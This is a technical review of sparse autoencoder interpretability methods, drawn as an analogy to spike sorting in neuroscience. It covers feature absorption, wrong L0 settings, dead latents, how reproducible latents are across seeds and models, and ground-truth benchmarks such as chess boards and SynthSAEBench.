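Hedging decreases as the dictionary grows, while absorption increases. Matryoshka SAEs reduce absorption, but their first latents, the inner group, act as a narrow SAE and hedge. In a toy model with one parent and three equally common children, weighting the inner group's loss at 0.25 made the two errors nearly cancel. When the children occurred on 2%, 20% and 50% of the parent's inputs, no single weight removed both errors. The best weight left some of the most common child mixed into the parent latent and a slight gap for the rarest.

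### The wrong number of active latents

Even an SAE with enough latents mixes features if too few latents can be active at once. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) used five perpendicular features, each present on 40% of inputs, so inputs contained two on average. One feature tended to occur with each of the other four. An SAE with an L0 of 2 recovered all five. With an L0 of 1.8, the latents for the other four features each took on part of the correlated one, even though training started from the correct dictionary.

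They give a two-feature example in which only one latent can be active at a time. Feature 1 occurs alone on 40% of inputs and together with feature 2 on another 40%, always at strength 1. The other 20% of inputs contain neither. The first two rows of the table are theirs, and the third follows from the same assumptions. All directions have length 1.

| Latent 1 | Latent 2 | Error, feature 1 alone | Error, both features | Average error |
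|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | Feature 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.40 |
| Feature 1 and feature 2, in the ratio 0.6 to 0.4 | Feature 2 | 0.31 | 0.08 | 0.15 |
| Feature 1 | Equal parts of both | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The correct dictionary has the largest error of the three. The dictionary with no error has a composite latent and no latent for feature 2.

In a larger test, with 50 features of which 11 were present on average, an SAE with an L0 of 5 mixed features in every latent. At that L0, its squared error was 2.73, compared with 4.88 for a dictionary of the true features, so choosing between them by reconstruction error would mean rejecting the correct dictionary. An L0 of 18 was also harmful, but many latents remained correct. Starting training with L0 too high and lowering it to 11 gave the correct features, whereas an SAE that started with L0 too low never fully recovered.

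Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also prove that a low L0 favours mixing whenever features sometimes occur together, but uncorrelated features did not mix in their five-feature experiment. The results probably differ because the proof assumes an SAE without the constant vector b. That vector can supply the average amount of a feature, so mixing helps only if the feature is more or less common than average when the other feature is present.

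Nobody knows the correct L0 for a language model, so the paper estimates it from the average similarity between latents' directions. Latents have more similar directions when they contain pieces of the same feature. In the toy models, this average was lowest at the true L0. In SAEs with 32,768 latents trained on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, it rose sharply below an L0 of about 200. Near that L0, small groups of latents were also best at detecting known properties of text.

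Most of the public SAEs surveyed in the paper have an L0 below 100, so composite latents may be very common. The estimate is better at ruling out low L0 values than at finding an exact optimum, because the curve for one Gemma layer was nearly flat over a wide range. There may also be no single right L0, since at 750 some latents seemed to be active too often and others not often enough.

Most sorters fix their templates before template matching, so a strict limit on the number of spikes makes them miss overlapping spikes but does not change the templates. A sorter that refits its templates under such a limit, like Song and colleagues' method, could in principle mix the templates together.

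### From two features to 256

Results from two or five features may not hold for larger numbers. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* tested this with 256 known features in 64 dimensions. When a child feature occurs only with its parent, theory for two features predicts one latent for the parent and one composite of both, as in the last row of the table above. But none of 200 trained SAEs contained a latent that matched a mixture of two features, nor did any of 3,300 more trained by a faster method. None of these SAEs recovered all the features either.

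There were no such pairs, but the latents apparently mixed many features at once, which a test for pairs would not count. Reconstruction was nearly perfect, yet the closest latent to a typical feature had a cosine similarity of only about 0.5 to 0.7, below the 0.95 required for a match.

Among the SAEs with 256 latents, the one that best matched the true features had an average of about 115 latents active per input (its L0), although only about six features were present. By the account in *Sparse but Wrong*, this L0 was much too high. A stronger sparsity penalty raised the L0 slightly, and doubling the training time changed almost nothing. These SAEs used a plain L1 design, so newer designs might do better. Still, theory about the best possible dictionary clearly does not reliably predict the one that training finds.

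### Merged by likeness or by company

Spike sorters merge two neurons when their spikes look alike, whether or not the neurons fire together. Most of the toy features above had perpendicular directions and mixed because of how often they occurred together. The closest parallel to over-merging is the case Bricken and colleagues proposed, in which a small dictionary covers a tight group of similar directions with one latent.

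The two errors can also have opposite scores. The table compares three cases:

- a unit that merges two neurons with 1,000 spikes each
- the combined latent from *Broken Latents*, over 1,000 inputs
- a hedged latent, over 1,000 inputs, with the frequencies that Chanin and colleagues used for two correlated features

The scores are for the first neuron or feature, and a latent counts as active at any strength above zero.

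| | Times active | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merged unit | 2,000 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Combined latent | 40 | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| Hedged latent | 325 | 0.77 | 1.00 |

By these scores, the combined latent looks like a fragment of a split neuron. The hedged latent is more like a merged unit, though it is only weakly active on the 75 inputs that contain the second feature alone.

The distribution of a latent's activation strengths might expose a mixture, in place of the refractory period that latents lack. In another experiment in *Broken Latents*, an SAE had five latents for 20 features, and two of the features never occurred without a third. The latents for those two each included part of the third feature. Their activation strengths formed four separate peaks, and each latent activated weakly when the third feature occurred without the latent's main feature.

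Penalizing weak activations removed the mixing in this toy model, but the method has not worked well on language models, possibly because the peaks in the distribution of activation strengths overlap. Even distinct peaks would not prove a mixture, because a single bursting neuron can produce spikes of two sizes, as a merged unit may, and one feature could occur at two typical strengths.

### Why latents die and how to revive them

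Training normally adjusts a latent only through inputs on which it is active. If a latent becomes inactive on every input, small changes to its encoder no longer affect the loss, so training doesn't revive it. In a TopK SAE, this happens to latents that stop ranking among the k strongest. An L1 penalty can also inactivate latents directly. When Chanin and colleagues added latents to SAEs with a strong penalty, most of the new ones soon died. They prevented this by lowering the penalty and gradually raising it again.

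Bricken and colleagues had revived dead latents by resetting them. In 2024, Gao and colleagues introduced a different remedy along with the TopK SAE, in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*. The SAE first reconstructs the input as usual, which leaves an error e. It then tries to rebuild that error using only the dead latents that respond most strongly, and training adds a further term to the loss:

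‖e − ê‖²

where ê is the rebuilt error. Dead latents thus get a training signal again, and it pulls them towards whatever the SAE reconstructs badly. JumpReLU SAEs, which give each latent its own activation threshold, often use a small penalty that pushes dead latents back up towards the threshold.

The share of dead latents varies widely between SAEs. It was below 5% in all four SAE designs that Jin and colleagues compared on Gemma-2-2B. *A survey detection channel overrides the pixels in an astronomical foundation model* (2026) describes an SAE with 32,768 latents, of which about 3,400 (10.5%) were alive.

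That SAE was nevertheless the best of 15 for steering, which means changing a model's behaviour by adding a chosen direction to its activations. It recovered 74.7% of the intended effect, compared with 53.5% for the SAE with the lowest reconstruction error. Retraining the same design from another random start could change the result by up to 18.4 percentage points, so the ranking is uncertain. But an SAE can evidently contain a useful direction even when most of its latents are dead.

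Whether dead latents are a problem depends on how many features there are. In *Broken Latents*, the ideal SAE has eight latents for four features, so four latents are dead. By contrast, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) treat dead latents in *SynthSAEBench* as wasted capacity and a sign of training problems. Their benchmark has 16,384 known features and a recommended dictionary of 4,096 latents, so each dead latent could have represented another feature. They suspect that dead latents explain why Matryoshka SAEs do worse on the benchmark at low L0.

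### Features without a latent

Features can be missing even if no latent is dead. If all 4,096 latents in that benchmark were alive and each matched a different feature, 12,288 features would still have no latent of their own. A dead latent is an unused slot, so it is a poor match for a neuron without a unit. A template that never fits any spike would be a better counterpart, and a sorter could delete it without losing anything.

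A dead latent also differs from a false positive unit, which contains spikes. The SAE counterpart of a false positive unit is an active latent that matches no feature, like nearly all the latents in the 256-feature experiment.

A missing neuron is most like a feature that no latent represents, and the two are missed for similar reasons. When the 20 features in *Broken Latents* were independent, the five latents represented the features with the highest frequency multiplied by squared strength, because leaving these out would have caused the most error. By the same measure, a neuron that fires once a second with 100 µV spikes counts as much as one that fires four times a second with 50 µV spikes. Spike sorters also tend to miss neurons that have small spikes or fire rarely.

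A latent may also seem to match a feature but never respond to it. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, trained a small network to compress 32 features into eight dimensions. The network dropped ten features and represented 22 well. Bal trained TopK SAEs with 128 latents on the network's activations, found the latent closest in direction to each of the 22 features, and presented each feature alone in 500 samples.

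In a good SAE with k = 4, all 22 features had a latent with a similarity of at least 0.90, but two of those latents never activated for their feature. In a degraded SAE with k = 13, the nearest latent never activated for its feature in 17 of the 22 cases. On average, only about one of these features was present at a time, so the degraded SAE's L0 was much higher than necessary.

Bal describes the 17 as 77% of the features that passed the similarity test. This is misleading because only one of them is reported as reaching 0.90, and SAEs of this type matched 11% of the features on average. In most of these cases, the nearest latent was probably not a match. When Bal repeated the experiment with stricter controls on the computation, 18 features passed in the degraded SAE, and three of their latents were silent, or four on a different computer system. The good SAE again had two.

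The silent latents in the main repeat run all occurred because the network had stored some features in pairs that pointed in opposite directions, and the similarity test ignored the sign. The test assigned one latent to both features in a pair, but a latent's strength cannot be negative, so it could respond to only one of them. One latent activated every time feature 1 was present and never for feature 8. Counting dead latents would not have revealed this problem, because that latent was not dead.

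Feature 8 may still have been in the SAE's output, because Bal checked only the nearest latent. Each feature occurred on 5% of inputs, with an average squared strength of one third. If each feature's direction had a length of about 1, leaving out one feature completely would add about 0.017 to the average squared error, and leaving out two would add about 0.033. The SAEs with k = 4 had a total error of about 0.011, so other latents probably reconstructed most of both features. If so, the two features are more like neurons whose spikes were assigned to the wrong units than neurons that the sorter missed.

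Bal also tested a public SAE for GPT-2 Small on 83 concepts, estimating each concept's direction from eight prompts that contained it and eight that did not. Only seven concepts had a latent with a similarity of at least 0.5 to the estimated direction, and one of those seven latents was silent. The other 76 may have no latent, or their estimated directions may be wrong because they came from so few prompts. One latent was the nearest match for eight concepts, including astronomy, cryptography and law. It could be a composite, or the eight estimates could share an error.

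## Probe drift compared with latents that change between training runs and models, 2024 to 2026

Probe drift has no close counterpart in SAEs. A probe moves during a recording while the neurons beside it stay the same. A language model's weights do not change while a researcher reads its activations, so the same text always gives the same activations, and a given SAE turns them into the same latents.

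Latents change if the researcher retrains the SAE, trains the language model further or switches to a different kind of text. Different things stay fixed in each case.

| Change | What stays fixed | What moves |
|---|---|---|
| Probe drift | The neurons | The probe's position, and so the shape of every nearby neuron's spikes |
| New random seed for the SAE | The language model and the text | The dictionary |
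| Further training of the language model | The SAE, if the researcher reuses it | The activations, and perhaps the features themselves |
| Different kind of text | The language model and the SAE | Which features occur and how often |

### Training an SAE twice on the same data

A random seed determines an SAE's initial weights. If the activations alone determined the dictionary, SAEs trained from different seeds would have the same latents in a different order. Comparing two such SAEs is more like giving one recording to two people to sort than like moving a probe, because the signal is identical both times.

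Researchers usually match latents by the cosine similarity of their decoder directions. In the 768 dimensions of GPT-2 Small, two random directions typically have a similarity about 0.04 above or below zero, so a similarity of 0.7 is very unlikely to arise by chance. As a control for their work on dictionaries of different sizes, Leask and colleagues compared two of the same size, which Shi and colleagues give as 3,072 latents. At a threshold of 0.7, 94% of the latents in one had a match in the other.

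Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found much less agreement. They trained two SAEs on Pythia-160M, a small open language model, changing only the seed and keeping the data in the same order. The two SAEs shared 42% of their latents, compared with 30% for SAEs trained on the larger Llama 3 8B.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2. For each latent in one SAE, they calculated the share of the other 95 SAEs that contained a matching latent. The average was about 75%, which is also the share of latents that should match between any two of these runs.

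| | Language model | Type of SAE | Latents | Share matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leask and colleagues | GPT-2 Small | L1 penalty | 3,072 | 94% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2 | TopK | 16,384 | 75% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia-160M | TopK | 32,768 | 42% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B | TopK | about 131,000 | 30% |

Paulo and Belrose used the strictest rule. They paired latents one to one, once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction, and counted a latent as shared only if both pairings gave it the same partner with a similarity of at least 0.7. But one-to-one pairing probably explains little of the difference. Paulo and Belrose report that choosing each latent's nearest neighbour instead barely changed the proportion of shared latents, and Gerasimov and colleagues also found that the two methods matched nearly the same latents.

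The similarity threshold has more effect on how many latents match between seeds. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) required a similarity of 0.9, and only 19.8% of latents matched after training on 200 million activations. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) reported three measures: the average similarity to the nearest neighbour, the share of latents above 0.7, and a strict rule like that of Paulo and Belrose.

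The SAEs also differed. Paulo and Belrose found that agreement fell as they added latents or let more of them be active at once, and rose with longer training. Gerasimov and colleagues found a large effect of the sparsity method, with 81% of the latents in an L1 SAE reappearing in nearly every run, compared with 52% in a TopK SAE with about the same number of active latents. The L1 SAE's reconstruction was worse, explaining 83% of the variance instead of 89%. Leask and colleagues used small L1 dictionaries, while Paulo and Belrose used large TopK ones, so both size and sparsity method favored higher agreement in the work of Leask and colleagues.

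### Latents that never come back

Comparing two runs cannot show whether all latents are somewhat unreliable or some are reliable and others are not. Paulo and Belrose trained nine Pythia SAEs, and about 35% of latents appeared in only one of them. If every latent had an independent 42% chance of a match in each new run, only about 1% would have no match in the other eight (0.58⁸), so many latents are specific to a single run.

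Gerasimov and colleagues compared latents across 96 runs, calling a latent stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%. In their main TopK setting, 52% of latents were stable and 10% were unstable. More training reduced the unstable share, but it levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

Removing unstable latents harmed the reconstruction and the language model's predictions much less than removing stable ones, even though the team removed four unstable latents for every stable one. The team did this to make the comparison fair, because unstable latents activated on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones. Many unstable latents responded to fragments of words or to punctuation.

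A latent can have a clear description without being reproducible. One of Paulo and Belrose's latents responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its description scored 0.865 out of 1 for predicting where the latent was active, but the latent had a similarity of only 0.10 to its partner in the other SAE. Gerasimov and colleagues also trained SAEs on an untrained version of GPT-2 with random weights. Stable latents became rare, but automatic descriptions could still score highly.

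An unstable latent may have no match because the new SAE has divided the same region of activation space differently. Suppose one SAE has latents along four perpendicular directions a, b, c and d. Another has latents along

(a + b + c + d)/2, (a + b − c − d)/2, (a − b + c − d)/2 and (a − b − c + d)/2

These directions are also perpendicular to each other and span the same four-dimensional space, but none has a similarity above 0.5 with any of the first four, so the two SAEs have no matching directions at a threshold of 0.7.

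In GPT-2, Gerasimov and colleagues found that the main directions among one run's unstable latents accounted for other runs' unstable latents nearly as well as for that run's own. They also built an artificial dataset with 80 features in general positions and another 20 confined to a single plane. SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly with every seed, but latents for the other 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time.

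The real subspace is far larger than a plane. By the team's measure, the unstable latents spread over about 60% of the available dimensions, or more than 450 in GPT-2 Small, compared with 80% for the stable ones. Knowing that a latent lies in such a large subspace therefore gives little information about what it represents. The team also cautions that some unstable latents may have other causes.

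Pooling latents from several training runs partly solves this problem. Gerasimov and colleagues built a new SAE from the latents that reappeared most often across runs, and after brief further training it reconstructed activations almost as well as an ordinary SAE. Some of its latents became less reproducible during that training, which suggests that unstable directions help with reconstruction.

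### Agreement that comes from a shared start

Two runs can also learn similar latents because they began with the same dictionary. Archetypal SAEs, introduced in 2025, restrict each latent's direction to a weighted average of typical activation vectors, and their developers reported better agreement between runs. *Ablating Archetypes* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) points out that all those runs started with identical decoder directions. It distinguishes stability, which is agreement at the end of training, from stabilization, which is the convergence of runs that start far apart.

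To separate the two, they gave an ordinary TopK SAE the same fixed start. The table shows the average distance between two trained dictionaries, where 0 means identical directions and 1 means perpendicular ones.

| | Vision model | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SAE, random start | 0.433 | 0.200 |
| Archetypal SAE, shared start | 0.243 | 0.170 |
| Ordinary SAE, shared start | 0.068 | 0.112 |

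The ordinary SAE agreed better than the archetypal one when both had a shared start. In a separate test on the language model, Brzozowski and Chung gave archetypal SAEs different random starts. After 50 million tokens, the distance between them fell from about 0.88 to 0.35, while ordinary SAEs reached 0.17, so the archetypal restriction slowed convergence in this setting. The restriction might help elsewhere, because the tests covered only one layer of one language model and a single class of images.

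A shared initialization has less influence as training goes on. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* compared two SAEs that started out identical but saw the data in a different order. Their overlap fell to 30% at the 0.9 threshold, not far above the 19.8% for SAEs with different seeds. Shared initialization may still affect other results, because Google DeepMind told Paulo and Belrose that every SAE in the public Gemma Scope collection used the same seed.

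Similarity scores can also be too high when the activations all lie far from zero in roughly the same direction, which makes unrelated vectors look alike. Brzozowski and Chung found an average similarity of 0.36 between typical activation vectors in Pythia-160M, which dropped to nearly zero once they subtracted the mean.

### Reusing an SAE after the model changes

Further training of the language model is the closest of the three changes to drift, because a fixed SAE is then applied to activations that have shifted. How well the SAE works depends on how much the model has changed. *SAEs usually transfer between base and chat models* tested SAEs on chat models, which are base models trained further on conversations. For Mistral-7B and Qwen 1.5 0.5B, an SAE trained on the base model preserved the chat model's predictions about as well as one trained on the chat model. The SAEs did not transfer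 for Gemma v1 2B, whose weights had changed unusually much. They also failed on the fewer than 1% of activations that were exceptionally large, such as those at the start of a text.

*How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) measured how much worse an SAE fits a model after pruning, which sets some of the model's weights to zero. On the original Gemma 3 1B, a public SAE left 1.1% of the variance unexplained. Pruning half the weights raised this to 2.4% with Wanda, which uses each weight's size and inputs, and to 7.7% with a method based on size alone. Pruning by size alone also reduced the average number of active latents from 11.4 to 4.5.

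Further training an SAE can repair its reconstruction without restoring useful latents. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) studied models trained on their own output. SAEs that were not updated became less reliable, especially in later layers, and further training largely restored the reconstruction. But in Pythia, information that individual latents had captured was spread across more latents. In Gemma, the effect depended on the layer and the measure.

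Researchers also use a fixed SAE to study what fine-tuning, or further training for a particular purpose, does to a model. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) argues that if the SAE is frozen, any change in its latents must come from the model. *From Weights to Features* (2026) turns this into a measure, which it calls the mean drift of latent i:

average over inputs of |fᵢ(x; θ) − fᵢ(x; θ₀)|

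where θ₀ stands for the original weights and θ for the current ones.

A drop in a latent's activation after fine-tuning does not show whether the feature weakened or changed direction. Suppose a latent's activation is the amount by which the signal along its encoder direction exceeds 0.5, so that a feature of strength 1 in that direction gives an activation of 0.50. The activation falls to 0.37 if fine-tuning weakens the feature by 13%, or if it rotates the feature by 30 degrees without changing its strength. A 60-degree rotation reduces the activation to zero. Similarly, a neuron's spikes can shrink on one electrode because the neuron is bursting or because the probe has moved. Reconstruction error helps to distinguish a rotated feature from a weakened one, because rotation leaves a component that the old latent cannot reconstruct, though other latents may reconstruct it and hide the error.

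### Following latents through training

The model changes much more during its original training, and developers of some open models publish checkpoints, copies of the weights saved during that training. *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training* (2024) compared latents' directions at intermediate checkpoints of Pythia-410M with their final directions and found that the latents moved toward those final directions in phases.

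*Features have life history. And we should care* (2026) trains a new SAE at every checkpoint and matches latents between consecutive checkpoints by the correlation of their activations on the same samples. It links successive matches with a correlation of at least 0.5 into a lineage, which shows when a latent first appeared and how long it survived.

Retraining the SAE could end some of these lineages even if the model did not change. If each latent had a 75% chance of a match at every step, which is the average in GPT-2, about 6% of lineages would survive ten steps (0.75¹⁰). The real loss would probably be smaller, because some latents reappear in almost every run. Comparing two SAEs trained on the same checkpoint would show how many lineages seem to end because of the SAE alone. UnitMatch, a program for matching neurons across days, makes a similar check by comparing two halves of one recording.

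*Learning to Read Out* (2026) describes an alternative that keeps each latent's identity fixed by design. It studies the matrix that turns Pythia-160M's final activations into scores for the next token. An SAE trained on the last checkpoint failed on early ones. Training 32 separate SAEs, one per checkpoint, gave a good fit, but they needed many more active latents and had no common numbering. A single dictionary spanning all the checkpoints solved these problems by giving each latent a different encoder and decoder direction at each checkpoint.

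DARTsort similarly lets a neuron's template change with the probe's position, but it derives the changes from a single estimate of the probe's movement. The spanning dictionary learns separate weights for every checkpoint, so it needs far more parameters. It also assumes that a latent with a given number represents the same feature at every checkpoint. That assumption is safe for a neuron, which remains the same cell even if its behaviour changes, but a language model may lose a feature during training and learn another.

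### A different kind of text

When only the text changes, the model and the SAE stay the same. The closest equivalent in a recording is an animal going from rest to running, which makes different neurons fire.

The text can nevertheless affect how well two SAEs seem to agree. Suvorikova and colleagues compared five SAEs on animal stories and family stories, using a very small language model trained on children's stories. Their measure of disagreement runs from 0, when matched latents have the same activation pattern, to 2, when they never activate together. It averaged 1.028 for the animal stories and 1.054 for the family stories. About two thirds of the difference between these averages came from changes in how strongly each latent was used, and the rest from changes in which latents activated together.

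The effect was clear but small, and it may not generalize. Suvorikova and colleagues found no clear difference between the topics in three larger models with ten seeds each.

### Deciding whether two units are one neuron

Experimenters who record for weeks need to know which units on different days are the same neuron. *Density-based longitudinal neuron tracking in high-density electrophysiological recordings* warns that they may otherwise count one neuron twice when they combine sessions.

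van Beest, Bimbard and colleagues (2024), in *Tracking neurons across days with high-density probes*, developed UnitMatch for this purpose. The user first sorts each session separately. UnitMatch then takes each unit's average spike and measures its size, its shape, how quickly it fades with distance, and how its centre moves across the electrodes. It turns these measurements into six similarity scores for every pair of units.

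The program sets its first threshold by comparing the two halves of one session, where the sorter has already identified the units. It applies this threshold across days to find probable matches, calculates their median change in position, shifts all the units by that amount, and repeats the search. Finally, it combines the six scores into a probability. In simplified form,

odds of a match = prior odds × r₁ × r₂ × … × r₆

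where each r is how many times more common a given score is among probable matches than among other pairs. If the prior odds are 1 to 200 and every score is five times more common among matches, the result is about 78 to 1, or 99%. Multiplying treats the scores as independent. If they contained only three independent pieces of information, the probability would be just 38%.

UnitMatch matched a median of 42% of units between consecutive days when the probe stayed in the brain. When experimenters reinserted the probe each day, and so almost certainly recorded different neurons, it matched only 1.9%. This is strong evidence that UnitMatch rarely produces false matches between sessions.

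A second check used the neurons' activity, which the matching ignores. Each neuron has a distinctive distribution of intervals between spikes, and these distributions were almost as similar for units matched across days as for one unit within a session. Leaving activity out of the matching also let van Beest and colleagues study how activity changes. Neurons in the visual cortex kept their preferences for weeks, but responses in the striatum, a deeper region, changed as mice learned a task.

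Much of the evidence for matching neurons across recordings comes from their position. *Long-term neuron tracking reveals balance of stability and plasticity in functional properties* describes a method for electrodes that give no spatial information. The method's recall was only 0.144 on UnitMatch's public recordings.

### Deciding whether two latents are one feature

Latents have no position in tissue, so researchers compare their directions, their activations or their effects on the model's output. Suvorikova and colleagues prove that comparing directions and comparing activations can give opposite results. Two latents may have the same direction but never activate together, like the pieces of a split feature, or have perpendicular directions but always activate together. In practice the two measures often agree, and Leask and colleagues found that they were closely related for pairs of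 latents with a direction similarity above 0.5.

Researchers comparing two SAEs can run exactly the same text through both, an advantage over experimenters recording from an animal, which never behaves exactly the same way on two different days.

Optimal transport has been used to match both neurons and latents. Yuan, Colonell and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-day neuron tracking in high-density electrophysiology recordings using earth mover's distance*, match neurons across days with the earth mover's distance, a form of optimal transport. Suvorikova and colleagues use optimal transport to match latents.

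In one example, two latents from different SAEs both respond to words such as "mom" and "dad". The method sends 98.75% of the first latent's weight to the second, but this makes up only 54.76% of the second latent's weight. The first is almost entirely contained in the second, while nearly half of the second corresponds to something else, which a yes-or-no match would not show.

These percentages are not probabilities that the latents are the same. Such a probability makes sense for neurons because two units either come from the same cell or do not. Suvorikova and colleagues caution that their fractions do not show that two latents have the same meaning or the same effect on the model.

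### Looking for a movement to undo

For SAEs, the equivalent of the movement that sorters estimate would be a change common to many latents, which researchers could then reverse.

Unlike probe drift, a new seed does not change all latents in a common way, since some return almost exactly while others disappear. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) notes that an SAE's exact symmetries are reordering its latents and rescaling them by positive amounts. Matching can undo both, but neither changes what the SAE represents. Researchers could look for a rotation that maps one run's directions onto another's within a subspace of unstable latents, but this would work only if the directions had the same arrangement in both runs.

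Changes between models offer a better candidate. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, convert one model's activations x into another's with an affine map,

x′ = Ax + b

where A is a matrix and b is a constant vector. They use such maps to transfer the weights of SAEs between models of different sizes, and find that small and large models represent information in very similar ways. A latent's direction d becomes Ad, much as a sorter can shift its templates to follow the tissue.

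But the map is much more flexible than a motion estimate. A map between two models with 768 dimensions has 590,592 parameters, whereas the simplest estimate of drift has one per time window. The map could therefore remove real changes along with apparent ones. If fine-tuning halved the strength of one feature, a map back to the original model could double it again, and the researcher would see no change.

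## What counts as ground truth for a latent, 2024 to 2026

Whether a neuron fired is a fact independent of the spike sorter's output, and an experimenter can sometimes check it with a second electrode. Researchers have no equivalent check for an ordinary language model, because nobody has a list of the features it represents. To judge whether a latent is split, absorbed or composite, they need another source of ground truth. Some have used games whose rules determine the right answer, and others have built artificial activations from known features. Most rely on indirect scores, which can be high even when the latents are wrong.

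### Known positions in chess and Othello

Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, trained SAEs on two small language models that predict the next move from written records of chess or Othello games. The models never receive the board, but the moves determine it, so the team always knew whether, for example, a knight was on f3. They listed 768 such properties for chess, one for each of 12 kinds of piece on each of 64 squares, and 128 for Othello.

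They used two scores, coverage and board reconstruction. Coverage is the F1 score of the latent that best detects each property, averaged over all the properties. For board reconstruction, they took every latent with a precision of at least 0.95 for a property, predicted the property whenever any of those latents was active, and compared the predicted board with the real one in new games. The table gives the best results.

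| | Chess: coverage | Chess: reconstruction | Othello: coverage | Othello: reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE on a model with random weights | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| SAE on the trained model | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Linear probes | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Splitting would produce this combination of low coverage and high reconstruction. If ten latents each detect a different tenth of the positions with a knight on f3, and none has false positives, the best of them has an F1 of only 0.18, but pooling all ten gives 1.00. Absorption would produce similar scores, since pooling also fills the gap in a general latent. Latents for common arrangements of several pieces would too, because they have high precision but low recall for each piece. The scores therefore show that information about one property is spread over many latents, but they don't identify which error caused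 this.

Comparing SAEs against known answers also revealed differences that the usual measures did not detect. SAEs with 4,096 and 8,192 latents did equally well on sparsity and on preserving the model's predictions, but the larger ones had better board scores.

However, the list describes the board and not the model, like a record of what an animal saw without a record of which neurons fired. The probes show that the information is present in the activations, but Shi and colleagues place a successful probe near the bottom of their scale of claims about a feature, because the model may not use that information.

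The model may also represent the board in different terms from those the researchers use. Karvonen and colleagues found that latents usually tracked "my knight" rather than "white's knight". When black is to move, a latent for "my knight on f3" responds to a black knight, which would be scored as a false positive against a list of white pieces. The team avoided this problem by using only activations from just before white's moves, when "my knight" is white's knight. In a less familiar domain than chess, researchers might miss the mismatch and blame the SAE for an error in their list.

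### Activations built from known features

Synthetic activations, the counterpart of simulated recordings in spike sorting, remove that doubt because the researcher puts the features there. In SynthSAEBench, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso create each activation by adding up known feature directions in 768 dimensions. There are 16,384 features, of which an average of 34 are present in each activation. The benchmark arranges 10,880 of the features in 128 trees, where a child feature can occur only with its parent and never with its siblings.

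Matryoshka SAEs scored best among the SAEs, with an F1 of about 0.88. Linear probes trained with the correct labels reached 0.974, so the activations contained information that the SAEs failed to separate. The true gap is probably wider, because the SAE score is an average over latents, each scored against the feature it most resembles, and a feature that no latent resembles doesn't lower it. SpikeForest's scoring had the opposite weakness of ignoring spare units.

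SAEs with a matching-pursuit encoder, the method borrowed from spike sorting, reconstructed the activations best but recovered the features poorly. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso packed the same features into fewer dimensions, these SAEs reconstructed the activations better but matched the true features less well. Crowding gives a step-by-step encoder more wrong directions that happen to fit part of the signal, so a better search does not help if the dictionary is wrong.

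Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, built a different test with 3,200 independent features in 100 dimensions. They gave each SAE 3,200 latents and the correct L0 of 20. When all the features were equally common, a TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them, while a Batch TopK SAE recovered three features, counting those with a similarity above 0.8. The designs that failed still explained about 70% of the variance. When some features were much rarer than others, TopK recovered 43% and the three other designs only 7 to 9%, almost all of them among the most common features.

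Matryoshka was one of those three designs, yet it came first on SynthSAEBench. Its nested training suits data with hierarchical features, which the second test lacked, but the tests also differed in dictionary size and in how closely the features were packed. In 100 dimensions, a typical feature has a similarity of roughly 0.35 to its nearest neighbour, compared with about 0.15 in SynthSAEBench.

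Spike-sorting researchers have the same difficulty with simulations, but they can check them against paired recordings. Magland and colleagues noticed through this comparison that most sorters made different errors on simulated and paired recordings. Nobody can make that check for synthetic activations. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that they do not know how many features a real model has or how strongly they are correlated, so they had to guess both.

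### Probing above 0.99 with the wrong directions

Researchers can also use synthetic data to test the indirect scores they apply to real models. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, trained 35 SAEs of five designs on SynthSAEBench and compared several SAEBench scores with how well the latents matched the true features.

The match is an average over pairs of latents and features:

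match = (1/n) Σ |wⱼ · dᵢ|

where wⱼ is the direction of a latent, dᵢ is the direction of the feature paired with it, both have length 1, and n is the number of pairs. An algorithm chooses the pairs that make the total as large as possible, using each latent and each feature at most once.

The one-to-one rule penalizes duplicates. Suppose two latents both point exactly along feature A, and feature B is perpendicular to A. Comparing each latent with its nearest feature would give a perfect score of 1.00. One-to-one pairing must match one of the latents with B, so the score is 0.50.

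The penalty for missing features is weaker. When there are four times as many features as latents, three quarters of the features go unpaired without lowering the score. A latent that represents nothing can still score about 0.15, because with so many features, a random direction will be about that close to one of them. The score is also unaffected by sign, as in Bal's similarity test, so a latent pointing the opposite way from its feature counts as a perfect match.

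The average match ranged from 0.56 to 0.79 across the trained SAEs. Very different dictionaries could score 0.79, such as one in which every latent is about 38 degrees off and one in which three quarters of the latents are exactly right and the rest represent nothing.

The probing score barely reflected this range. For each feature, the test trained a classifier on the 16 most informative latents to detect whether the feature was present. Accuracy was above 0.99 for almost every SAE. The test used equal numbers of inputs with and without the feature, so the rarity of the features doesn't explain the high accuracy.

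A classifier can succeed with wrong latents by combining them. In an invented example, perpendicular features A and B each have strength 1. One latent points along (A + B)/√2 and the other along (A − B)/√2, and neither latent's strength can fall below zero.

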